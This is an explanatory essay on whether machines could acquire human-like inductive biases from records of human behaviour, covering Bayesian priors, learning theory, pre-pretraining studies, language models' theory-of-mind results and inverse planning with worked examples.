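# Learning inductive biases from human behaviour instead of internet text

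## What an inductive bias is and what is being proposed

An inductive bias is whatever leads a learner, human or machine, to prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the data it has seen. Cognitive scientists use the idea to explain how people learn so much from so little. A person may learn a language from an amount of data comparable to 50 to 100 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words (*Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026), while language models often train on tens of trillions (*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026). One explanation for this gap is that people start with better biases. The proposal is that machines could acquire similar biases from records of what people see, do, choose and believe, which internet text may carry poorly.

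### Why the data never settle it alone

Suppose an engineer trains an image classifier on photographs of red apples and green pears, and the classifier labels every photograph correctly. It may have learned to tell the fruits apart by shape or by colour. Both rules fit every training photograph, so the training set doesn't determine which one the classifier will apply to a green apple.

The usual definition of bias goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes his definition as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than strict consistency with the training examples. Mitchell argued that consistency is never enough, because it gives a learner no grounds for predicting anything about examples it hasn't seen. Bias in this sense doesn't imply prejudice, and it includes both a preference for simple rules and factual knowledge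 of the subject.

Bayesian statistics gives a way to write this down. The learner starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before it sees any data. After seeing data D, it gives hypothesis h a probability proportional to P(D | h) × P(h), where P(D | h), the likelihood, is how probable the data would be if h were true. Both fruit rules predict every training label, so their likelihoods are equal and cancel:

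P(shape | D) / P(colour | D) = P(shape) / P(colour)

A learner that starts out favouring shape over colour by four to one still favours it by four to one after a thousand red apples and green pears, because both rules predict the same labels for them. A single green apple labelled "apple" does change the odds. If one label in twenty is wrong at random, that label is 19 times as probable under the shape rule as under the colour rule, so the odds move from 4:1 to 76:1. A learner that started at 4:1 in favour of colour ends up at nearly 5:1 in favour of shape.

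When people have few examples to go on, groups of them can make the same mistake. *From Priors to Predictions* (Do, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) studied 13,606 human trials on 75 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule was to turn green any connected region of fewer than three tiles. Some people recoloured the blue and grey regions instead, and others only the blue ones, as if colour mattered and size did not. Careless errors would be scattered, but here groups of people gave the same wrong answer. Do and colleagues attribute this to different priors about which features matter. This is a plausible hypothesis, and if it is right, anyone who copies human biases risks copying some that lead to wrong answers.

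### What a good bias saves

Learning theory puts a number on the saving. Take a finite set H of hypotheses, one of which is exactly right, and a learner that picks any member of H that agrees with all its examples. Zhang (2019), in *The PAC learning model*, proves that

m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

random examples suffice. Here |H| is the number of hypotheses, ε is the error rate one is willing to accept on new cases, and δ is the acceptable chance of ending up with something worse. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".)

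The proof starts with a hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. The probability that it gets m random examples all right is below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the probability that at least one of them gets all the examples right is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

If ε and δ are both 0.05, the formula gives about 337 examples for 2^20 (about a million) hypotheses. A bias that rules out all but 2^5 (32) of them reduces this to about 129. Each halving of H saves about 14 examples. These numbers of examples guarantee success, but a learner may well need fewer. Zhang also points out that the bound gives no useful guarantee for modern networks with far more parameters than training examples. It shows the direction of a bias's effect but can't predict how much text a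 chatbot needs.

The saving depends on the truth being among the 32 hypotheses. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) splits a learner's error into two parts. Estimation error comes from having only a finite sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Approximation error is the error of the best hypothesis in H, and more data does not reduce it. Suppose a bias leaves the fruit classifier with only colour rules, in a shop where a fifth of the fruit is green apples and the rest is red apples and green pears in equal numbers. The best it can do is call every green fruit a pear, which will be wrong one time in five however many examples it sees. If H might not contain the truth, Zhang's bound for the same 32 hypotheses also rises to about 5,700 examples, and it guarantees only an error within 0.05 of that of the best hypothesis in H.

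A bias need not exclude anything, however. *How to Shift Bias* distinguishes an exclusive bias, under which the learner does not consider certain concepts, from a preferential one, which enough evidence can overturn. A prior that gives every hypothesis some probability is preferential. The proof above still works for a learner that picks the most probable hypothesis fitting all its examples, provided ln(1/p) replaces ln|H|, where p is the prior probability of the truth. If p is 1/32, the learner needs 129 examples, as before. A badly wrong prior that gives the truth a probability of only 2^−40 raises that number to about 614 but does not prevent learning.

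Having no bias does not work either. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version of the "no free lunch" theorem for yes-or-no classification. For any learning algorithm and any training set size below half the number of possible inputs, there is a task that some rule solves perfectly but on which the algorithm has at least a one-in-seven chance of erring on at least an eighth of cases. This is because, if every way of labelling the unseen inputs is equally admissible, the labels of the seen inputs carry no information about the unseen ones.

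### Where a network's biases come from

A neural network's inductive bias comes from several design choices, not from a written prior that an engineer could read and edit. The most familiar of these choices is the architecture, which is how the network's units connect. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so what it learns about a shape in one corner carries over to the others, and it learns to classify images from less data than a network without shared filters.

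Much smaller changes also matter. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) altered only the activation functions of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. An activation function is the curve that a unit applies to its input, and 128 numbers were enough to describe the new ones. Across more than 6,000 small models, curves tuned to a particular dataset improved learning on that dataset, and this held for all seven datasets tested. But curves tuned to mathematics made models worse at language and code. By the theorem, no bias suits every task, and this trade-off appears here between ordinary kinds of training text. The models had at most 120 million parameters, so it is unknown whether larger ones would gain as much.

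The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights during training, is another source of inductive bias. Many settings of the weights may fit the training data about equally well. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that the choice of optimiser affects which of these settings training reaches, as well as how fast, and that engineers could use this to build in the biases they want.

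Earlier training data is the source of inductive bias that matters most for the proposal. A network that has already learned something starts its next task from different weights, which incline it towards some solutions over others. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, cite earlier work on meta-learning, which is training a network on many small tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. A network with meta-learned starting weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture with ordinary starting weights needed roughly 20,000. In their own experiments, they trained 430 models of four architectures. One task was to learn a concept such as "red and square" from five labelled pictures. The four architectures reached between 64 and 72 per cent accuracy from random starting weights.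 With meta-learned weights, they reached between 82 and 86 per cent and differed less from one another.

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) gives a theory of why a bias learned on some tasks should help with others. The learner faces an environment of related tasks, such as recognising each of many handwritten characters, and looks for a set of hypotheses that contains good solutions to most of them. Correcting for small rotations, for example, helps with every character. When a neural network learns the features, the number of examples needed per task scales as a + b/n, where a is the number a task would need if the right features were already known, b measures how complex the choice of features is, and n is the number of tasks. If a is 100 and b is 10,000, each task needs 1,100 examples when there are ten tasks and 110 when there are a thousand, up to a constant factor.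 Baxter also reports an experiment in which a similarity measure trained on 400 Japanese characters worked for 2,600 characters not used in training.

The guarantee covers only new tasks from the same environment. Bencomo and colleagues saw this limit in a task about remainders after division, where they trained networks on odd divisors and tested them on even ones. One type of network, given 20 examples as images, had an average squared error of 0.12 on divisors from its training and 0.87 on the new ones. So any source of training tasks should be judged by how much structure it shares with the tasks one cares about.

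### The proposal as three claims

*Humanizing Language Models*, by Hussain, Mata and colleagues, presents a modest version of the idea, which is that data other than text, such as behavioural and brain data, may bring a language model's internal representations closer to human knowledge. The fuller version, in which machines would also learn in a more human way, depends on three separate claims.

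1. Internet text lacks something that helps people learn from little data.
2. Behavioural data, meaning records of what people do as opposed to text written for readers, contain it.
3. Training on those data can turn it into a bias that helps a network on new tasks.

Any of these three claims could be false while the other two are true. Researchers disagree about what text lacks, if anything, given how much of human life people have written about. Recordings of behaviour may also lack whatever is missing from text. For example, a video of someone opening a cupboard shows the movement but not what the person expected to find inside. Finally, a network can extract a great deal of information from a dataset during training and use it only to predict more data of the same sort.

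A network trained on thousands of human choices may become very good at predicting such choices. This is useful, but it is different from learning an unfamiliar task quickly. Research on language provides some support for the third claim. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu et al., 2025) cites a finding that models trained on speech addressed to children acquire a better bias for the nested structure of sentences than models trained on standard text collections. The choice of human data can therefore change a network's bias, at least when the data are words.

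### Watching, fitting choices and interacting

"Behavioural data" covers at least three arrangements. In one, the network learns from video of people doing a task. *HumanEgo* (2026) describes a robot controller that learns from egocentric video, filmed by a camera that a person wears while doing the job. On a bread-serving task, the controller succeeded 95 per cent of the time after 30 minutes of human video, compared with 65 per cent after 30 minutes of recordings in which a person steered the robot remotely.

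Another approach is to train a model on people's choices. The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues made by further training the language model Llama 3.1 on data from 160 psychology experiments, including gambling games and memory tests. According to the summary in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), Centaur matched human behaviour better than both Llama and existing cognitive models, including on tasks absent from its training. The experimental data record people's decisions in settings that experimenters designed, without the sights and movements that a video captures.

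Alternatively, the machine can interact with people, so that its actions affect what it can learn from. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) built learners that infer which model of the world best explains both their own experience of an environment and the advice they get from others. To interpret the advice, the learners use a language model to approximate how people with particular beliefs would give advice. This approach still depends on text, because text supplied the learners' understanding of what advice means.

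### How to tell whether a network has acquired a bias

Three tests bear on the third claim. The most direct measures whether the network needs fewer examples to reach a given performance on a new task. Another checks whether the network picks the same rule as people when two rules fit the data equally well, as with the apples and pears. A network that passes this test is more human-like, which helps only where the human preference is a good one. The hardest test is transfer to tasks unlike those in training. Bencomo and colleagues' networks failed at this regardless of architecture.

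The bread-serving result is impressive robotics, but by these standards it is weak evidence of an acquired bias, because the videos showed people doing the same job the robot was tested on. Centaur does transfer to new experiments, but the skill it transfers is predicting people. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2025) comes closer to meeting the first test, with a network that takes its biases from a Bayesian model and then learns from limited natural language.

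Each test also needs a control, a second network trained on the same amount of some other kind of data, usually more ordinary text. Otherwise any gain may come simply from extra training. Research on "pre-pretraining" uses the same design with non-behavioural data, and shows why the control matters. Researchers briefly train a language model on artificial sequences, such as strings of matching brackets, before training it on text, in the hope of giving it a bias towards the structure of language. Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, found that starting with music or artificial grammars improved later prediction of text compared with a random start, but that additional language data worked better still.

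Stern and colleagues reproduced a published gain of about 5 per cent from training first on patterns generated by simple grid-based rules. But when they changed the scale of the models' random initial weights, the text-only model improved more than the other, and the gap closed. With the same total amount of computation, starting with artificial data never beat training only on text. When the artificial training was added without reducing the text training, it helped models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit disappeared by a billion. This is what one would expect from a real but modest bias, since a prior matters less as evidence accumulates.

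Yamaguchi and colleagues got a more favourable answer with larger models. As a control, they replaced the brackets with an equally long warm-up on ordinary text. This warm-up barely changed average benchmark scores, and the brackets beat it in 10 of 12 comparisons. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the brackets saved at least 21 billion tokens of later training. The disagreement is still open because one group measured benchmark scores while the other mainly measured text prediction, and Stern and colleagues object that the larger study never varied the starting weights. Even the favourable study weakens the original explanation, because the gains went with a better ability to retrieve words from far back in a passage and showed no consistent link to grammar, the bias the brackets were supposed to teach.

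## What text already teaches, and rival explanations of the gap

The proposal's first claim is that internet text lacks something that helps people learn from little data. The main evidence is that language models train on far more words than people learn from. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, cite estimates that a person learns a language from 10 million to 100 million words. A model that trains on 10 trillion words gets between 100,000 and a million times as many. Models trained on about as many words as a child gets have a less impressive command of language.

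But counting words leaves out most of a child's experience. In an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the psychologist Laura Schulz points out that babies choose what to look at and when to look away, and that older children ask questions and interpret gestures. The article also describes a study of 144 babies, who looked longer at scenes that offered new information than at familiar ones. A learner that picks its own examples can get more from each one than a learner that reads whatever it is given. This objection makes the gap look smaller, but it supports the proposal, because sights and actions are what the proposal would add.

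Evolution also gives babies a head start. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist quoted in the same article, thinks this head start has little to do with language and a lot to do with general kinds of reasoning and learning problems. If so, a model has to learn from text both what a child inherits and what a child learns. It may then be fairer to compare a child with an already trained model by giving both something new to learn.

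### What text teaches about people's choices

Text may give a distorted picture of people. Writers rarely state the obvious, such as that a man who put his keys in a drawer later looked for them there. Stories also tend to report beliefs outright ("she thought the shop was open"), whereas in real life an observer has to infer them from what someone does. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, add that editing removes mistakes and fallacies from books and articles, so models may overestimate how rationally people behave.

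The models tested are now old. The test used 9,831 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain against an even chance of $10, each with answers from at least 15 people. The classic rational rule is to take the option with the higher expected value, the probability-weighted average payoff. People followed this rule only loosely, and their choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rule's. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule. For GPT-4-Turbo, adding this reasoning raised the correlation with the rule from 0.41 to 0.93, but the correlation with people's actual choices only from 0.60 to 0.64. GPT-4o's predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions of what humans would choose.

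Liu and colleagues also asked the models what proportion of people would choose each gamble, and the results were similar. This is evidence against blaming part of the mismatch on the yes-or-no format, in which a single prediction cannot match a group of people who split 60 to 40.

In another experiment, the models saw which set of objects a person had chosen and inferred what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those that people made from the same choices. People also interpret others' choices as if those choices were rational. The models seem to have learned how people think about each other's behaviour, but not how people behave. This is good evidence for the first claim, at least for gambles, because records of real choices contain what the models were missing.

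It is less clear whether this holds for current models. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* (December 2025) reported a similar result. Other recent studies mostly examine what models choose for themselves rather than how they predict people's choices. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99.2 per cent of the time when its expected value was higher than that of the sure option, and 2.6 per cent when it was lower. Bini and colleagues (2026) found a more mixed pattern, in which larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences but often gave the rational answer in tasks about beliefs.

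Even when a model's choices look human, the reasons behind them may differ from people's reasons. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models on choices between standard and premium products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when a cue framed the purchase as a pleasure, such as a treat after a small reward, as when a cue framed it as practical. The theory being tested says that such cues work on people by making them care more about quality and less about price. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. The study compared the models with this theory and not with new human participants, so its comparison depends on the theory being right.

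Records of behaviour may not be the only way to close the gap. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) describes a model trained only on artificial arithmetic. Its internal representations predicted human choices best when the probabilities and amounts in its training problems appeared about as often as they do in the real world.

### Stating a belief and using it

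Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others and predict their actions from them. Psychologists test it with stories about false beliefs. A character puts an object in one place, it is moved while they are away, and the child being tested has to say where the character will look for it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about as many of forty newly written stories of this kind as six-year-olds do. But GPT-3.5 often failed when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made simple changes. In one story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5's answers did not reflect that the character would now know what was inside. The model probably failed because it had picked up the usual form of these stories from its training text.

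*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) presents a harder test that never mentions seeing or believing. In one of its 1,147 stories, Mary takes a can of crisps to the supermarket till, and the crisps inside are mouldy. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. GPT-5 scored 98.5 per cent on what the characters knew, 64.4 per cent on what they would do and 40.0 per cent on whether it was reasonable. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the last result suggests a systematic error. The model would make this error if it judged Mary by what the reader knows.

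When Gu and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about what the character knew into the prompt as a reminder, the model's accuracy rose from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent on behaviour and from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent on judgement. GPT-4o also improved, but still got only 42.2 per cent of the judgements right. Claude, at least, had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it by default. That looks more like a missing bias than missing information, which is a reason to doubt that text leaves these facts out.

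Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It identified what characters knew 99.4 per cent of the time but predicted their behaviour only 28.9 per cent of the time, or 63.2 per cent with a reminder. They also tried brief extra training on stories about nested beliefs. Training the models to predict the stories' words did not help. Training them to choose the right answers to questions about the stories did better by 13.0 percentage points for Llama and 15.7 for GPT-oss-20B, but did not help Qwen-2.5-7B. So more story text may help less than practice at using it. But Llama did better still without extra training when the same answered questions were in its prompt.

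Larger models have done well in games where they must act on a belief. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had GPT-5 play rock-paper-scissors, with meaningless letters standing for the moves, against computer opponents at three levels of sophistication. GPT-5 adapted to each opponent's depth of reasoning and outperformed the human participants. In a second game, about whether to work or shirk when a boss may be checking, it earned about as much as people did. Other models earned more in that game when they had to predict the boss's move first. But one of them, DeepSeek, predicted no better than chance, so the higher earnings aren't proof of better insight.

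*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a coordination game. Two copies of a model, each given a different profession, had to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. In one version, only the first player knew the other's profession, so the sensible choice for both was the word associated with the second player's profession. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this choice almost every time, while most of the 13 other models succeeded in only 20 to 30 per cent of games. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to consider what its partner knew.

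People share some of the remaining failures. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied questions such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four people watched each other watch the cake move, that one event settles the answer, however long the question. The paper introduced questions in which each layer depends on a different event. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-6 Sol fell from 92.0 per cent correct with one layer to 32.5 per cent with four, and Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 69.5 to 16.0 per cent. People got only 6.7 per cent right with four layers, though they couldn't reread the stories.

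### Biases that come from text

Griffiths and colleagues make the strongest case against the first claim. They accept that a network's need for so much data shows that it begins without human-like biases, but point out that training on text can give it very different biases from those it started with. They cite studies in which trained language models learned logical concepts from a few examples, matched people at analogies and combined familiar parts in new ways. The models also make some human-like errors, such as judging whether an argument is logically valid partly by whether its conclusion is plausible.

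The likely mechanism resembles the meta-learning described earlier. Text contains many passages that set up a pattern and then continue it, so a model that predicts the next word gets practice at picking up new patterns quickly. Griffiths and colleagues don't think the resulting biases are fully human-like. Changes in capitalisation or spelling can still alter a model's answers in unexpected ways.

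Recent results on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a system learns unfamiliar games, also count against the idea that trained models can't learn new things quickly. When the test launched, people could solve all of its games and frontier models scored under 1 per cent (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, March 2026). Claude Opus 5 set a record in July, judging by the results listed in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026), and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, November 2026).

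These models are trained on text, images, people's ratings of answers, and tasks that reward success. Their scores therefore don't show how much text contributed or rule out that records of human behaviour helped. The scores do suggest that the gap is now mostly in how much data a model needs before it can learn quickly.

### Built-in structure

If that gap does need an explanation, poor data is only one candidate. Another is that people start with structure that networks lack. Tenenbaum (2026) takes this view in *Language Is Not All You Need*, arguing that brains are built from the start to model the world, predict the effects of actions and choose the actions that serve their goals. Mice do this with no language and with brains about a thousand times smaller than ours. On this view, language greatly extends an existing ability to think.

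Language models have a smaller role in Tenenbaum's alternative. Suppose someone says that a table has tall stacks of red blocks and short stacks of yellow ones, and asks which colour will fall off more if the table is bumped. A language model translates the description into a short program that describes the scene and what is uncertain about it. The program then simulates many possible versions of the bump and counts the falling blocks. Averaged over several translations and simulations, the system's answers predicted people's judgements almost as well as an earlier model that worked from pictures.

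In most such work, scientists write at least part of the world model by hand. Tenenbaum's group has a prototype that builds a small model for each new problem, such as judging an athlete's strength from the results of several races. The prototype can take in unexpected facts, for instance that one athlete slept badly. But it gets its background knowledge from a language model, so it is better evidence for combining text with structured models than for replacing text.

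Work by You and colleagues on nested beliefs gives this view some independent support. They had language models convert each story into a list of who saw what and who knew about it, and an ordinary program then worked out the answers. Average accuracy across four models was 76.6 per cent, compared with 55.2 per cent when the models reasoned in words. However, the researchers designed the rules for this kind of question, so the result shows that structure helps with reasoning but not whether it speeds up learning.

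Tenenbaum's examples of what language models get wrong are weaker evidence. OpenAI's o1 could not play tic-tac-toe in December 2024. A year later, GPT-5.2 had a perfect score on a hard high-school mathematics contest but scored below 75 per cent on one for third and fourth graders. In a study from January 2025, models were poor at judging whether towers of blocks would stand. The MIT article also describes a demonstration by Tenenbaum in which a chatbot couldn't read the distorted word in a CAPTCHA. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The tic-tac-toe failure is a poor guide to systems that score above 70 per cent on unfamiliar games, and the other tests would need repeating on current models to show whether the failures persist. Tenenbaum's broader point that these systems have uneven abilities holds up better, and the results on theory of mind support it.

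### Built-in rewards and better algorithms

Evolution may instead have supplied better training signals. Adam Marblestone, a former neuroscience researcher at DeepMind, makes this case in an interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Training tries to reduce a measure of error called a loss function. A language model's initial training uses a very simple one, which measures how badly the model predicted the next word. Marblestone suspects that evolution gave the brain many specific loss functions, for different areas and different stages of development.

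This is puzzling, because evolution can't have produced a reward for concepts our ancestors never encountered. In the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone describes an answer from Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a mostly fixed steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. Suppose an inborn circuit makes a person flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards them. Part of the learning subsystem learns to predict the flinch. Its inputs include everything the person has learned, so it eventually responds to the words "there's a spider on your back". The reflex is now attached to a new concept and can shape further learning.

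A 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman illustrates how such signals could make ordinary experience more informative. In the model, an inborn detector responds when one thing makes another move, and labels the first thing as a hand. If the infant can also detect faces, and assumes that people tend to look towards hands, it can learn to tell where someone is looking. If infants learn this way, a network that only predicts the next frame might learn much less about people from the same video.

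The biological evidence fits Byrnes's account but doesn't test it very directly. A 2023 study of mice found that a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where a complicated steering subsystem would be. In young songbirds, certain neurons signal how closely each note matches an older tutor's song. This shows that the brain can compute elaborate rewards, but not that these rewards explain why people need so little data. Marblestone accepts that many details of the theory still need working out.

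People may also have a better learning algorithm, and machines might be able to learn more from the text they already have. Marblestone suggests that the cortex may learn to predict any part of its input from any other part. Language models usually learn only to predict what comes next, so they may learn less from the same sentence. Stern and colleagues' experiments with initial weights show on a small scale that training choices matter. Nobody has yet shown that such changes could close a 100,000-fold gap.

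### What would tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different when researchers change one ingredient and hold the others fixed.

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Richer data | Swapping some text for behavioural data reduces the examples needed on unrelated new tasks, and an equal amount of extra text does not. |
| Built-in structure | With the same data, a system that has a general world model learns new tasks from fewer examples, including tasks its designers did not plan for. |
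| Built-in rewards | With the same video, adding a few simple signals for faces, hands or movement lets a network learn things that plain prediction misses. |
| Better algorithms | A new training method reaches the same ability on new tasks from a small fraction of the same text. |

The last result would be the strongest evidence against the first claim, because it would show that the text contained enough. The explanations can also be true together, which complicates the tests. In the model of hands and gaze, the infant needs both to see people and to have the inborn cue. An experiment that added video but kept plain prediction might therefore find no benefit, even though the video contained the necessary information.

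## Inferring beliefs and desires from actions by inverse planning

When someone opens a cupboard, looks inside and closes it again, anyone watching can guess that what she wanted wasn't there. Machines can make such guesses by inverse planning, which means inferring an agent's beliefs and desires by working out which ones would make its observed actions sensible. The method starts with a forward model, which predicts what someone with particular beliefs and desires would do, and then uses Bayes' rule to reason from actions back to beliefs and desires.

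### From beliefs and desires to actions

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) built the version of inverse planning that more recent systems start from. Its agent goes through three steps each time it moves.

1. It sees part of the world, namely whatever is in its line of sight. Walls hide the rest.
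2. It updates its belief, which is a list of ways the world might be with a probability for each. Suppose a student thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a Mexican food truck is parked behind a building and a 30 per cent chance that a Lebanese one is. When he turns the corner and sees the Lebanese truck, its probability goes to 100 per cent.
3. It picks an action. Each action has a value, which is what the agent expects to gain from it, given its beliefs, minus the effort.

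The third step uses noisy rationality, the assumption that an agent picks better actions more often but sometimes picks a worse one:

P(action) = exp(β × value of that action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

The number β sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at a very high β it almost always takes the best action. At β = 1, it picks an action about 2.7 times as often as an alternative worth 1 less, and about 20 times as often as an alternative worth 3 less.

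The values take later moves into account as well. Walking round a building to see what is parked there has a cost, but the student may get a better lunch as a result. Baker and colleagues didn't give their agent a separate desire for information, because planning ahead already makes looking worthwhile. If the building had a window nearer than the corner, the model would in some cases predict that he goes to the window first. (Computer scientists call this kind of set-up a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.)

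### From actions back to beliefs and desires

An observer sees only the actions. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each combination of belief and desire behind them:

P(belief, desire | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The forward model supplies the first factor on the right, and the second is the observer's prior. The observer multiplies the two for every combination, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

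An office worker leaves her desk for a drink. One kitchen is 1 step away and another is 3 steps away. She knows that the near one has tea and the far one doesn't. One of the two has coffee, but the observer doesn't know which one she thinks it is. She walks past the near kitchen to the far one. The drink she wants has a utility of 5 to her, each step reduces her utility by 1, and β = 1. The observer considers the four combinations of which drink she wants and where she thinks the coffee is, and starts with a probability of one quarter for each.

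| She wants | She thinks the coffee is | Value of going far | Value of going near | Probability of going far | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Far | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.953 | 0.997 |
| Coffee | Near | 0 − 3 = −3 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0.0009 | 0.001 |
| Tea | Far | 0 − 3 = −3 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0.0009 | 0.001 |
| Tea | Near | 0 − 3 = −3 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0.0009 | 0.001 |

In the first row, going far is better by 3, so its probability is 1 / (1 + e^−3), or 0.953. In each of the other three rows it is worse by 7, so its probability is 1 / (1 + e^7), or about 0.0009. The equal priors cancel, and the posterior for the first row is 0.953 / (0.953 + 3 × 0.0009) = 0.997.

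The observer has learned what she wants and what she believes from one short walk. The calculation did not use the coffee's actual location. If the coffee is in the near kitchen, she has a false belief, and the observer has detected it without asking her anything. Some actions are less informative. If she had stopped at the near kitchen, the last three combinations would each have had a probability of about 0.33.

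The conclusion is fairly robust to changes in the prior. If only one worker in a hundred both wants coffee and thinks it is in the far kitchen, the posterior is still 0.91. The posterior depends more on β. If β is 0.1, people wander almost at random, and the posterior is only 0.37, not much above the observer's original prior of 0.25.

Beliefs can also vary in degree. If a coffee drinker thinks there is a probability p that the coffee is far away, going far is worth 5p − 3 to her and going near is worth 5(1 − p) − 1. Going far is better only if p is above 0.7, so if she goes far, that is evidence of how sure she was. This calculation treats her trip as a single choice. If she could glance into the near kitchen as she passed, a model of her planning would have to account for that.

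Baker and colleagues' full equation has a factor for each step of the forward model, as well as the prior:

P(percept | situation) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(action | new belief, desire) × P(old belief, desire, situation)

The percept is what the agent sees. The situation is one of the unknowns, so an observer can also use someone's behaviour to infer facts about places that only that person can see.

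### How closely the model matches people

To test whether people reason this way, Baker and colleagues made short animations of a student crossing a campus to get lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks come to the campus, but it has only two parking spots. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot when he leaves his office. He walks past it and round a building until he can see the far spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked. Then he turns back and goes to the Korean truck. People watching this judged that he liked Mexican food best, and that he had set out thinking the Mexican truck was probably behind the building. The Mexican truck never appears, so the rule "people want what they walk towards" can't produce this answer.

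The analysis used ratings from 16 people in MIT's pool of research participants. For each animation, they rated how much the student liked each truck and how strongly he had believed, at the start, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. The 78 animations varied the trucks present, the layout, the starting point and the path. The researchers excluded five that showed paths no rational agent would take, which removed some of the hardest cases for the model.

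In a second experiment, 176 people recruited online looked at 19 drawings of a walker's path and had to work out where three food carts were. They knew that the walker preferred Afghani food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. In one drawing, the walker sees the north spot, goes to look at the west spot, and returns to eat at the north one. If the north spot had his favourite, he wouldn't have gone west. If it had the Colombian cart, he would have checked the east spot too before eating there. So he ate at the Burmese cart, and he must have found the Afghani cart closed in the west, or he would have kept looking for it. Most people worked this out, and the model gave the same answer.

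Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones. One assumes the agent's beliefs are always true, as inverse reinforcement learning (inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour) usually does. Another leaves out the effort of walking. The third, a motion heuristic, predicts ratings directly from features such as movement towards a truck, without representing mental states. The numbers below are correlations between each model's predictions and people's average judgements in scenarios not used to fit that model.

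| Model | Desires (trucks) | Beliefs (trucks) | Locations (carts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Beliefs always true | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

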